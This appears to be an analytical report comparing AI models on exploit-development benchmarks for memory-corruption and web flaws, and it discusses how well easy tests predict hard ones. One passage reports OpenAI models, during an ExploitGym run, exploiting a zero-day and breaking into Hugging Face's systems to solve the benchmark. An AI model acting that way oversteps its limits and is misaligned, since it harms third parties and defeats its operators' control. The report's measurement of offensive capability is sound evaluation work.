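Neither of the two strongest models found programs easiest and kernels hardest, as the tiers would predict. Of all the tasks in each set, Mythos Preview succeeded on 4.8% for programs, 9.2% for V8 and 1.6% for the kernel, so its success rate on the browser engine was nearly twice its rate on ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 1.9%, 1.6% and 4.1% respectively, doing best on the kernel. These percentages rest on small numbers, and GPT-5.5's kernel figure represents only eight exploits.

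Different mitigations may be part of the explanation. For programs, the team enabled ASLR and stack canaries. For V8, it enabled ASLR and the engine's sandbox. For Linux, it enabled kernel ASLR and restricted user namespaces, a feature that gives unprivileged users access to more of the kernel's code. Nobody has shown that these three sets of mitigations are equally strong. The target tiers therefore partly reflect the strength of the defences that ship with each target, and could change when a vendor adds a new one.

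The reruns probably overstate how much the defences helped. Across all seven models, 69 of 369 exploits succeeded again with the defences on, but some of the others might also have failed in a rerun with the defences off, because a model doesn't always repeat a difficult success. On ExploitBench, for example, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could fully exploit. Wang's team didn't do reruns with the defences off for comparison. It also didn't rerun tasks that had failed the first time, so the number of exploits possible with the defences on could be higher than 69.

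### Does success on programs forecast success on kernels?

Across the seven models, the rank correlation between program successes and kernel successes is about 0.93, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. This is weaker support for the forecast than such a high correlation would usually be, because five of the models had at most one kernel success. The correlation mostly reflects that the same two models were far ahead on both programs and kernels, and of those two, the one with more program successes had fewer kernel successes.

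The correlation between programs and V8 is lower, at about 0.84, although the top three models are in the same order on both sets. The disagreement comes entirely from models with three or fewer V8 successes, where one lucky run can move a model by two places, which makes the correlation fragile. Five of the seven models also come from two companies, so they are hardly independent cases.

GPT-5.5's lead on the kernel is probably not luck. It solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12. If no task was solved by both, two equally good models would end up at least that far apart about one time in eight, and any overlap would make chance a less likely explanation. The known differences in procedure favoured Mythos Preview, if anything. It had extra instructions, and its exploits were judged only by an AI, which wrongly accepted two of the 58 exploits that Wang and colleagues checked by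 hand. However, the time limit may have put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. In longer runs it kept finding new exploits well past two hours, whereas Opus 4.6 found nearly all of its 15 or so in the first half hour. With more time, Mythos Preview might have caught up on the kernel.

Mythos Preview's overall lead is fairly robust to the weight an evaluator gives to kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 does better. Mythos Preview leads by 6.7 percentage points on the 705 program and V8 tasks taken together, and GPT-5.5 leads by 5.2 points on the kernel tasks. If kernel tasks carry a share *w* of the total weight, GPT-5.5 comes out ahead when 5.2*w* > 6.7(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above about 56%. Kernel tasks make up 21% of the suite. Even if the three sets had equal weight, Mythos Preview would lead by 15.8% to 13.2%.

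The forecast is much less accurate on timing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 checkpoints are dated seven weeks apart. Between them, successes on programs rose from 38 to 71 and on V8 from 15 to 27, while kernel successes rose from 1 to 22. An evaluator who assumed that kernel successes would grow in proportion to program successes would have predicted about two. The same method would have worked quite well for Anthropic's models, whose program successes rose ninefold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, from 12 to 107, while kernel successes rose from 1 to 12. In both cases, a starting count of one is too small to extrapolate from reliably. But this was all the evidence available before the jump, and it would have given evaluators false reassurance about GPT-5.5.

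A defender also has to consider attackers who use several models or don't care which flaw they exploit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had only 91 successes in common, and the seven models together solved 190 tasks in two hours. Adding the six-hour runs of two Claude models brings the total to 239. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 also shrinks if any route to the protected flag counts, with 226 successes against 210 instead of 157 against 120. Most of the alternative routes used a more useful flaw near the assigned one, but in a few cases the agent gave up on the assigned flaw and searched for new ones. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), OpenAI models in an internal ExploitGym run in July exploited a zero-day in a package-cache proxy and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to solve the benchmark.

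### ExploitBench and the type of flaw

ExploitBench holds the target fixed and leaves all of V8's normal defences on. Lee and Brumley gave each model the fix for a known flaw and up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one tool call. They ran each model three times on each of the 41 flaws and credited it with every ability it showed in any run. All nine models reached the faulty code on at least 38 flaws, unsurprisingly, since the fix shows where the code is. The later stages separate the models much more clearly.

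| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
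| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Success at one stage is a mediocre predictor of success at the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside the sandbox on more flaws than any other public model but never escaped it, while GPT-5.5 built them on fewer flaws and escaped twice. When OpenAI's own coding tool replaced the standard test program, GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on one flaw, and each run cost about a fifth as much.

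Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had a primitive inside, a success rate of 60%. From there, it went on to run its own code 86% of the time. The sandbox was therefore still the hardest part for Mythos Preview, though it no longer stopped the model altogether. Lee and Brumley write that the model faced no boundary within the ladder, because its chance of getting outside the sandbox once it had a primitive inside was essentially 1. However, they calculate this only for the 21 flaws where it did get outside, which nearly guarantees that result.

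Prompting also changed the results. When the test program reminded Mythos Preview to use up its turns and to submit partial work, the model got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the results, reports that the model ran its own code on 21 flaws across both sets of runs. This account and Lee and Brumley's differ on who did the testing. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's developers for verification, while Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. Automatic grading leaves a company little room to inflate its model's results, but the discrepancy is still worth resolving.

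Lee and Brumley offer an explanation for why the public models got primitives from WebAssembly flaws but never from compiler flaws. The code relevant to a WebAssembly flaw is in one place and involves few rules. To exploit a compiler flaw, a model has to follow how several stages of optimisation interact and when the engine decides to compile a function. Compiler flaws also rarely cause a crash. The compiler generates the wrong code without touching forbidden memory, so the model gets little feedback, much as it does with a missing permission check.

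The conclusion that flaw type largely stopped mattering for Mythos Preview rests on its 18 complete exploits, which used six WebAssembly flaws, three from the "JIT-compiler family" and nine from a "historical" group. These counts can't support the conclusion without the number of flaws of each type in the test. The best evidence for those numbers is a chart that divides 1,008 runs into 359 on WebAssembly flaws, 226 on compiler flaws, 102 on JavaScript flaws and 321 on others. If the 41 flaws divide in the same proportions, about 15 are WebAssembly flaws and 9 are compiler flaws. Mythos Preview would then have exploited about 40% of the WebAssembly flaws and 33% of the compiler flaws.

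Those rates are close, but the numbers are too small to show that type has stopped mattering. If a compiler flaw were only half as likely to yield a complete exploit as a WebAssembly flaw, Mythos Preview would be expected to exploit about two of the nine compiler flaws, and it exploited three. The categories are also unreliable. The "historical" group, which supplies half of the successes, isn't a type of flaw. The three "compiler" successes are labelled with an optimising compiler, V8's interpreter and a language feature for releasing resources, so perhaps only one is a compiler flaw in the usual sense. The test does show that type no longer separates some success from none, though it may still affect the success rate.

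People misjudged the difficulty of an exploit in one case that Lee knew firsthand. The known exploits for a 2023 V8 flaw worked only some of the time. Lee and the author of one of them had privately discussed a more reliable approach but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that approach even though no public description of it existed.

ExploitBench also provides some of the cost information that Sanabria found missing from the Cyber Weapon Index. Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204, so 123 runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. Google's V8 exploit competition offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a similar flaw. However, the model started with each flaw and its fix. Its exploits also lacked most of what an attacker would need, such as a useful payload, a way to evade detection software, and reliability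 on V8 versions other than the one tested.

### Crashing a program and taking it over

CyberGym, the source of most of ExploitGym's program tasks, tests a less advanced stage, in which the agent gets a description of a flaw and only has to cause the crash. When CyberGym appeared in June 2025, the best systems did this for about 20% of the flaws, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst that argues for harder tests. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, and several companies now claim more than 90%.

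In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview took control through 20.6% of the program flaws. Very roughly, it could take over one program for every four it could crash in CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 could take over about one for every six. The comparison isn't exact, because ExploitGym leaves out some of CyberGym's flaws and adds others. It understates the gap between crashing a program and taking it over in one respect, because ExploitGym supplies the crashing input that agents have to find in CyberGym. It exaggerates the gap in another, because every CyberGym task has a crash to find but many of the same flaws may have no exploit.

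CyberGym had also stopped separating the leading models. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, 1.3 points below Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview solved 50% more program tasks in ExploitGym. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes the same point about early comparisons of the two models in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum, which hid a gap that became clear once ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available. Small differences near the top of CyberGym may not mean much anyway, because depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from mismatches between the flaw's description, its fix and the expected crash.

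The gap between the two stages persisted in later models. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber improved on GPT-5.5 by less than 4 points on CyberGym but by more than 13 on ExploitGym. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model had become better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A model probably needs to be good at finding or reproducing crashes to exploit them, but in 2026 a high score on those tasks has been a poor measure of how close a model is to exploitation.

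### Scores since May

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the V8 test, according to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, explains that this score combines the abilities Astra showed over five attempts at each flaw, and that OpenAI warns the model may have seen some of these old flaws before. Astra scored 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's Italian article on the launch, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*.

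The drop from 100% to 39.0% could come from memorisation, a harder mix of flaws, or both. Either way, the original score is weak evidence of how Astra would do on a newly disclosed flaw, the case that matters most for users who haven't yet installed a fix. But 39.0% on fresh V8 flaws is still high for a task that no public model could reliably do in May. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is also the first model to reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's safety framework, which covers autonomous zero-day exploits against hardened systems.

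ExploitGym still leaves room for higher scores. Astra scored 42.4%, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* reports the result for a specialised successor in November. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from May, because OpenAI's comparison gave GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95%, about twice the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues measured. OpenAI may have counted exploits of other flaws, which would raise the earlier score to 23.4%, but a longer time limit or a different setup could also explain the difference. The overall percentages also don't show how much of the improvement came from kernels. There has certainly been some improvement there, since OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a search with its cyber model that validated 948 privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel.

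The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used ExploitBench in July to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can now download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 exploited none of the 41 V8 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable US models did so for 20 on average. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, the leading US models 76.2%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model, 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

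UK AISI and CAISI also tested the models on a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The three ranked in the same order on the V8 test, which is some evidence that a hard memory-corruption test can predict how models rank on quite different attacks.

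The V8 test failed as a threshold, though. Kimi K3 couldn't complete a single browser-engine exploit, but it completed the whole attack on the network in one of ten attempts. As in Booz Allen's results, waiting for success on the hard test would have given no warning. The range starts with the attacker already inside, has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so this result applies to small, weakly defended organisations, but there are many of those.

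The institutes' overall cyber score for Kimi K3 also deserves caution. The score normally combines results from many tasks, but they had to estimate Kimi K3's from ExploitBench's 41 V8 tasks alone, so they give it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. That margin allows for bad luck on the 41 tasks, but it may not allow for V8 exploits being a misleading sample of Kimi K3's abilities. A model trained on a lot of web hacking and very little browser work would look weaker overall than it is.

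Another open model succeeded at browser exploitation soon after Kimi K3 scored zero. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026, of Epoch AI, not the Lee behind ExploitBench) found that GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is a different target from V8, so this doesn't show that GLM 5.3 would have passed the test that Kimi K3 failed. Future scores for Moonshot's models will be harder to interpret because the company announced in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A low exploit score for that model could reflect the curbs rather than how far open models are behind the frontier.

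## Controlled tests across web flaws and memory flaws

Web exploitation and memory corruption share general skills, such as reading code and running tools, but not much specialised knowledge. A model that can get past login checks may therefore be unable to write a kernel exploit. No published study appears to have tested the same models on comparable exploitation tasks of both kinds. The closest available evidence gives little reason to expect models to rank in the same order on both, and shows that web scores depend heavily on how testers set up the task.

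### Web scores in 2025 and 2026

CVE-Bench scores depend a lot on what the agent is told and on the software around the model. *CyberEvolver* reports that a simple agent using the open model Kimi-K2.5 solved 37.5% of the tasks in 16 attempts when it had a description of the flaw, and 20% without one. When the agent could revise its own prompts and tools between attempts, it solved 45% with the description and 37.5% without it.

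On BountyBench, Zhang, Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that agents with the full bounty report could exploit between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws. Finding flaws was much harder, but knowing the class helped. The agents together found flaws worth $5,855 with no information and $10,275 when given the CWE number, which identifies the class. Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) report in *Antiproof* that a purpose-built system did far better, detecting 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws. These totals pool access-control, injection and other flaws, so they don't show which classes became easier.

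Realistic web targets are still difficult. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, solved 31 of 110 web exploitation tasks (28%) with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the memory flaws in ExploitGym with one attempt at each. The two tests differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but the gap in success rates is smaller than one would expect from the usual difficulty tiers.

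### Eighty web flaws and the login problem

*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually detailed results by class. The study gave agents the source code and public description of 80 web flaws. The agent had to get the application running, find the flaw and exploit it, with an hour, a $5 budget and no web browser. The best combination, the OpenHands agent with Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws within three tries.

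| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Got the application running | Full success within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | Input alters the template that JavaScript objects share | 75% | 63% |
| Cross-site request forgery | Another site makes a logged-in user's browser send a request | 80% | 60% |
| Path traversal | A file name reaches outside the intended folder | 45% | 36% |
| Cross-site scripting | Input runs as a script in another user's browser | 21% | 16% |
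| Server-side request forgery | The server sends requests to an address the attacker picks | 15% | 15% |
| Remote code execution | Input runs as code on the server | 8% | 8% |
| SQL injection | Input runs as part of a database query | 8% | 0% |

The types rank in almost the same order in both columns. SQL injection, a standard example of an easy class, came last largely because the agents could rarely get the applications and their databases running. Prototype pollution came first because it usually occurs in a small library that needs little setup.

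Even when Liu's team supplied the running application and the exact location of the flaw, the same agent's exploits triggered it only 18% of the time. Liu and colleagues attributed much of this to logins, which they tested on 12 SQL injection flaws. The agent triggered 67% of them when it was given a login token, 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it had no help with logging in. Averaged over all nine combinations of agent and model, the rates were 50%, 28% and 3%. The flaws were the same each time, so the amount of help with logging in can be enough to move a class from the bottom of this ranking to the top.

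These barriers have probably shrunk, since XBOW (2026), which sells automated security testing, reports that GPT-5.5 completed logins faster than any other model it had tried. But the barriers still matter when comparing web results with memory-corruption results, because ExploitGym gives the agent the compiled program and an input that triggers the flaw. If an agent scores lower on the web test than on the memory test, that may only mean the web test left more of the preparation to the agent. None of the seven types is a missing permission check, so the study provides no direct evidence about the class usually placed in the bottom tier.

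### Why human and machine difficulty differ

There is some direct evidence that people and models find different flaws hard. *PACEbench* (2025) reports how often human users of a Chinese training platform solved each of 15 web flaws. The rates vary a lot within a class, from 51% to 87% for three SQL injection flaws. Only 32% of users solved a flaw that lets an attacker read arbitrary files, while 71% solved one that allows malicious file uploads. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested models on the same two flaws and found roughly the reverse. The models succeeded relatively often on the file-reading flaw and less consistently on the upload flaw. Two flaws are not much evidence, though, and the platform's users may have chosen which flaws to attempt.

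Permission flaws provide a clearer reason for the difference. The security company Semgrep has tested models on one kind, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which an application accepts a record's number without checking that the user may see or change the record. Its *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) compares two short functions that look up a user by number. One returns a username and email address, which the application is meant to make public. The other returns the whole record, including a home address and passport number. The code is nearly identical, and neither function crashes. To tell that only the second has a flaw, a model has to know what the application was meant to allow.

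Memory corruption breaks a rule that is the same in every program, so a model can rely on a sanitizer to detect it without understanding what the program is for. A person can tell at once that a customer shouldn't see somebody else's invoice, but may need weeks to turn a crash into an exploit.

Some of the model's disadvantage comes from missing tools rather than poor reasoning. Shakevsky and colleagues discuss an authentication bypass in a remote-login program that exposed more than 212,000 devices to complete takeover. Sanitizers can't detect the flaw, so their system has to show that it can do something specific, such as bypass the login on a test copy, and a program checks the result. This gives the model a signal much like a crash, although someone first has to define what an unauthorised user should not be able to do.

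### How well models find permission flaws

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on large Python applications in 2025. The agent's reports of permission flaws were correct more often than its reports of SQL injection (22% of 59 reports, compared with 5% of 38). To recognise the SQL flaws, it had to follow data through several files, which it did poorly. These figures don't measure how many flaws the agent missed.

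Claude Code's accuracy depended heavily on where the application checked permissions. When the application had no check at all, 11 of its 16 reports were correct. When the check was spread over several files or the web framework applied it automatically, all 37 of its reports were wrong, because it had looked at one function, seen no check there and reported a flaw.

By 2026 the main problem was that models missed flaws. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested five models on an application with 27 known permission flaws, running each model five times. Each model found about 15% of the flaws per run, and all of them missed the same 19. Their reasoning about the flaws they found was generally sound, since they stopped reporting them when Semgrep fixed the code and mostly still reported them when it renamed the variables. But they found missing ownership checks on file downloads, the standard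 tutorial example, and overlooked the same mistake on documents and prompts. Semgrep chose this application because it was the hardest of the four it uses, and models do better on the others.

Even a model that writes browser exploits can miss most permission flaws. Semgrep (2026) reported in August that Mythos, running in Anthropic's Claude Security product, found 13.9% of the known IDORs in four applications, and 80.1% of its reports were correct. Semgrep's own product found 59.9%, with 57.5% of its reports correct. Semgrep built the test and sells the product that found more, so the comparison may be biased, but Mythos's low detection rate fits the earlier results.

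These results don't show that permission flaws are harder than V8 flaws, because the tasks were different. Lee and Brumley gave each model the fix for a known V8 flaw, while Semgrep asked models to search whole applications for flaws. Once someone has pointed out a permission flaw, exploiting it can be trivial. In BountyBench's Lunary example, the agent logs in as one user and deletes another user's project.

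### AISLE's test of small models

In April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the published Mythos Preview analysis. Fort founded AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability detection. Eight models each received the function containing the FreeBSD overflow that Mythos Preview had exploited, with a little context about where the function's data came from. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

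The models differed sharply on a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that involves integer overflow. Fort gave GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an A+ for reconstructing the whole problem and gave Qwen3 32B an F for declaring the code robust. A third test used a short Java program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but discards the user's input before building the query. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly called it vulnerable, while Qwen3 32B got it right in three of four runs. Several much larger models also failed this test, but Fort first ran it in May 2025, and newer models such as Opus 4.6 pass.

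Fort concludes that there is no stable best model for cybersecurity, and the grades give this limited support. The four models that mostly passed the SQL injection test got A−, B−, C and F on the OpenBSD flaw, and the four that failed it got A+, B+, C+ and D, so passing the first test did not help predict the grade on the second. But the comparison covers only eight models and one item of each kind, and the SQL item tests whether a model avoids a false alarm rather than whether it can carry out an attack.

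The main objection is that the hard part of a search is knowing where to look. Fort had already selected the code. Some prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound, the behaviour behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledges both limits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* criticises public discussion of the test for often going far beyond what AISLE had claimed.

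False alarms are a more damaging problem. After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the fixed code, Fort ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and fixed versions. All six found the flaw in the vulnerable code every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b correctly called the fixed code safe every time. Three models called the fixed code vulnerable in all three runs. A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have scored perfectly on the original FreeBSD test, so eight successes out of eight are weak evidence of skill.

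The models also didn't write any working exploits. They answered questions, without tools, about how exploitation might proceed, and none came up with the method that Mythos Preview had used to deliver an exploit too large for the overflow. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on frontier models but argues that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models under conditions closer to Anthropic's, giving them the whole file instead of one function and running each model eight times. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two runs, and no other model did so. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the flaw in every run when given only the relevant function. On the OpenBSD flaw, only one of the 40 whole-file runs put the right function first. Semgrep's strict scoring makes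 the results look a little worse than they were, since no model earned full marks on FreeBSD even with the function isolated. Still, most of the difference between the whole-file and single-function results came from how much code the model had to search.

Results also vary between testers. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security company Vidoc got Opus 4.6 to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed every time. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight runs.

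AISLE replied on 14 April with *System Over Model*, in which Fort describes a simple scanner that sends every file to a cheap model and then has a model review each finding several times. Six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs when given the full 1,653-line file, and raised one false alarm in 18 runs on the fixed version. Fort's team then ran the scanner on about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files and reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising reports. The maintainers had confirmed some of these bugs by the time Fort published.

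The reply largely answers the complaint about preselected code, and the review step greatly reduced false alarms on this flaw. The result is weaker evidence for other classes, because Fort tuned the prompts for memory flaws in C and C++ and concedes that the scanner would probably miss many of AISLE's more complex logic flaws. The scanner also produced no working exploits, so AISLE has shown that cheap models can find some memory flaws with the right software around them, but not that they can use those flaws to take over a machine.

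### Models with scores on both kinds of flaw

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched study, though it tests finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Ten small models searched for 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered, and each model was told which files to examine. Over four passes, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript applications, 63% in PHP applications and 31% in C programs. This order appears to match the familiar tiers, which rank web flaws as easiest and memory flaws as hardest.

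Memory corruption can't be the whole reason why C flaws are hard to find, because the broad class of authentication and authorisation flaws was also much harder to find in C than in the other two languages. The test includes 37 of these flaws, spread over all three languages. An average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with 5.8 for PHP and 3.0 for C. Simecek and colleagues estimate that language explains more than twice as much of the variation as vulnerability class. They suspect that the evidence in C programs is often spread over many function calls outside the files that the model sees.

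HoF-Bench therefore gives some reason to doubt class tiers, but it can't settle whether web success predicts memory exploitation. All its authors worked for or with AISLE, and the test leaves out any flaw that AISLE's system missed. Simecek and colleagues also cite an earlier AISLE study of 50 models and 50 flaws that modelled detection with three separate abilities instead of one, which fits the idea that a single "cyber skill" score loses information.

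The best available comparison for exploitation combines results from different tests. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) scored models on permission flaws using F1, which combines the share of reports that are right with the share of real flaws found and is low if either is low. The table lists those scores and Mythos's score from August alongside the number of flaws that models exploited in ExploitGym with the defences off.

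| Model | Permission flaws, without Semgrep's software (F1) | Permission flaws, with Semgrep's software (F1) | ExploitGym (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | – | 4 (GLM-5.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | – | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7/4.8 | 28% | 53% (4.8) | 7 (4.7) |
| Claude Mythos | 24% | – | 157 (Mythos Preview) |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% | 120 |

Without Semgrep's software, the two models that are far ahead on memory exploitation come last on permission flaws. Across the five models, the rank correlation between the two skills is −0.8, but chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Several model versions also differ between the two sets of results, the agents used different software, and Semgrep warns that its June figures come from one run on one dataset.

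The setup can also reverse the models' ranking. Semgrep's software lists the places where an application accepts requests and directs the model to them. With this software, GPT-5.5's score rises from 20% to 61% and passes that of Opus 4.8, which matches the order of the GPT and Claude Opus models on ExploitGym. The negative correlation therefore probably doesn't reflect a real trade-off between the two skills, but an evaluator who had only the scores without this software would have worried about the wrong models.

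### What saturation does to a correlation

A test that nearly everyone passes can't correlate strongly with a test that few pass, even if the underlying skills are closely related. Suppose 95 of 100 models pass an easy web test, 10 pass a hard kernel test, and all 10 of those also pass the web test. This is the strongest relationship possible with those pass rates, but the correlation is only √[(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.90)], or about 0.08. A model that passes the web test has a 10.5% chance of passing the kernel test, compared with 10% for all models. Failing the web test is more informative because it rules out success on the kernel test.

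If only 50 models passed the web test, the correlation could reach 0.33, and passing would double a model's chance of kernel success to 20%. In the extreme case, AISLE's FreeBSD test, all eight models passed, so the results can't correlate with anything. A low correlation with a saturated test is therefore not evidence that two skills are unrelated.

Pooling old and new models, by contrast, would tend to produce a high correlation simply because newer models are better at almost everything. That correlation wouldn't help anyone decide which of two models released in the same month is closer to writing kernel exploits.

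Some tests of the easy classes are not saturated. Models miss most of the permission flaws in Semgrep's test, and GPT-5.5 failed more than 70% of *AgentCyberRange*'s web tasks. Scores on tests like these could at least distinguish between current models, but it is unknown whether they would predict the ability to exploit memory flaws.

### What a matched study would need

A matched study would give the same models the same software, time and budget for both kinds of flaw. The flaws should come from similar code, ideally the same C programs, since HoF-Bench suggests that differences in language and program size could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of vulnerability class. Each flaw would need a known working exploit, so that impossible tasks don't lower the memory score as they may in ExploitGym. The designers would also have to supply running applications and test accounts, or the web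 score would partly measure how well the models set these up.

Success should mean the same thing in the web and memory halves of the test, such as reading a secret the attacker has no right to see. Finding a flaw and exploiting it would need separate scores, because permission flaws can be hard to find and trivial to exploit. Each half should include some tasks that the best models fail and some that weaker models pass. Using recent flaws would reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers.

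The study would also need many more models than the existing comparisons. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. With 30 models, it would narrow to about 0.31 to 0.79, though this still assumes that models from the same company are independent. The designers should record each model's release date and general coding score, then check whether adding the web score improves predictions of memory exploitation. If it doesn't, evaluators could predict memory exploitation just as well from an ordinary programming test.

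## AI searches for vulnerabilities in real software

When a model searches production code, nobody has chosen the flaws in advance, so the results show which classes of vulnerability it finds in real software. These results are harder to interpret than test scores because the company doing the search picks the software, decides which findings to pursue and publishes only some of them. The largest searches of 2026 found mostly memory corruption, partly because they mainly covered programs written in C and C++.

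### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple procedure for Anthropic's own searches. The model ranked each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote reports. A final copy filtered out flaws that were real but unimportant.

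The targets included every major operating system and browser, cryptography libraries, web applications and the software that separates customers in a cloud data centre. Carlini's team chose to concentrate on memory flaws because critical systems are mostly written in C and C++, a sanitizer can confirm a memory flaw almost perfectly, and the team had long experience of exploiting such flaws. Mythos Preview also found several authentication bypasses that let a stranger become an administrator, and others that let a stranger log in without a password or second factor. Carlini and colleagues don't count the flaws by class.

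Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software allows a partial count. On 2 November, it listed 95 public CVE records, each labelled by vulnerability class.

| Class | Public CVE records |
|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 65 |
| Failed checks of certificates or signatures, and weak encryption | 9 |
| Injection | 6 |
| Access control | 5 |
| Other, including path traversal and integer errors | 10 |

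About two-thirds of the records are memory corruption flaws, but four of the ten labelled "critical" are not. Those four are a database injection, a code injection, a forged-certificate flaw and a complete bypass of a chat server's login. The list covers only flaws whose disclosure period has ended, so the mix could change as Anthropic reveals more.

By the same date, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates in total, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws before anyone has checked them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, many without outside review, and maintainers had fixed 629. The dashboard doesn't count exploits, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate what share of the findings an attacker could exploit.

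Partners also searched their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that together they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's delivery network, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

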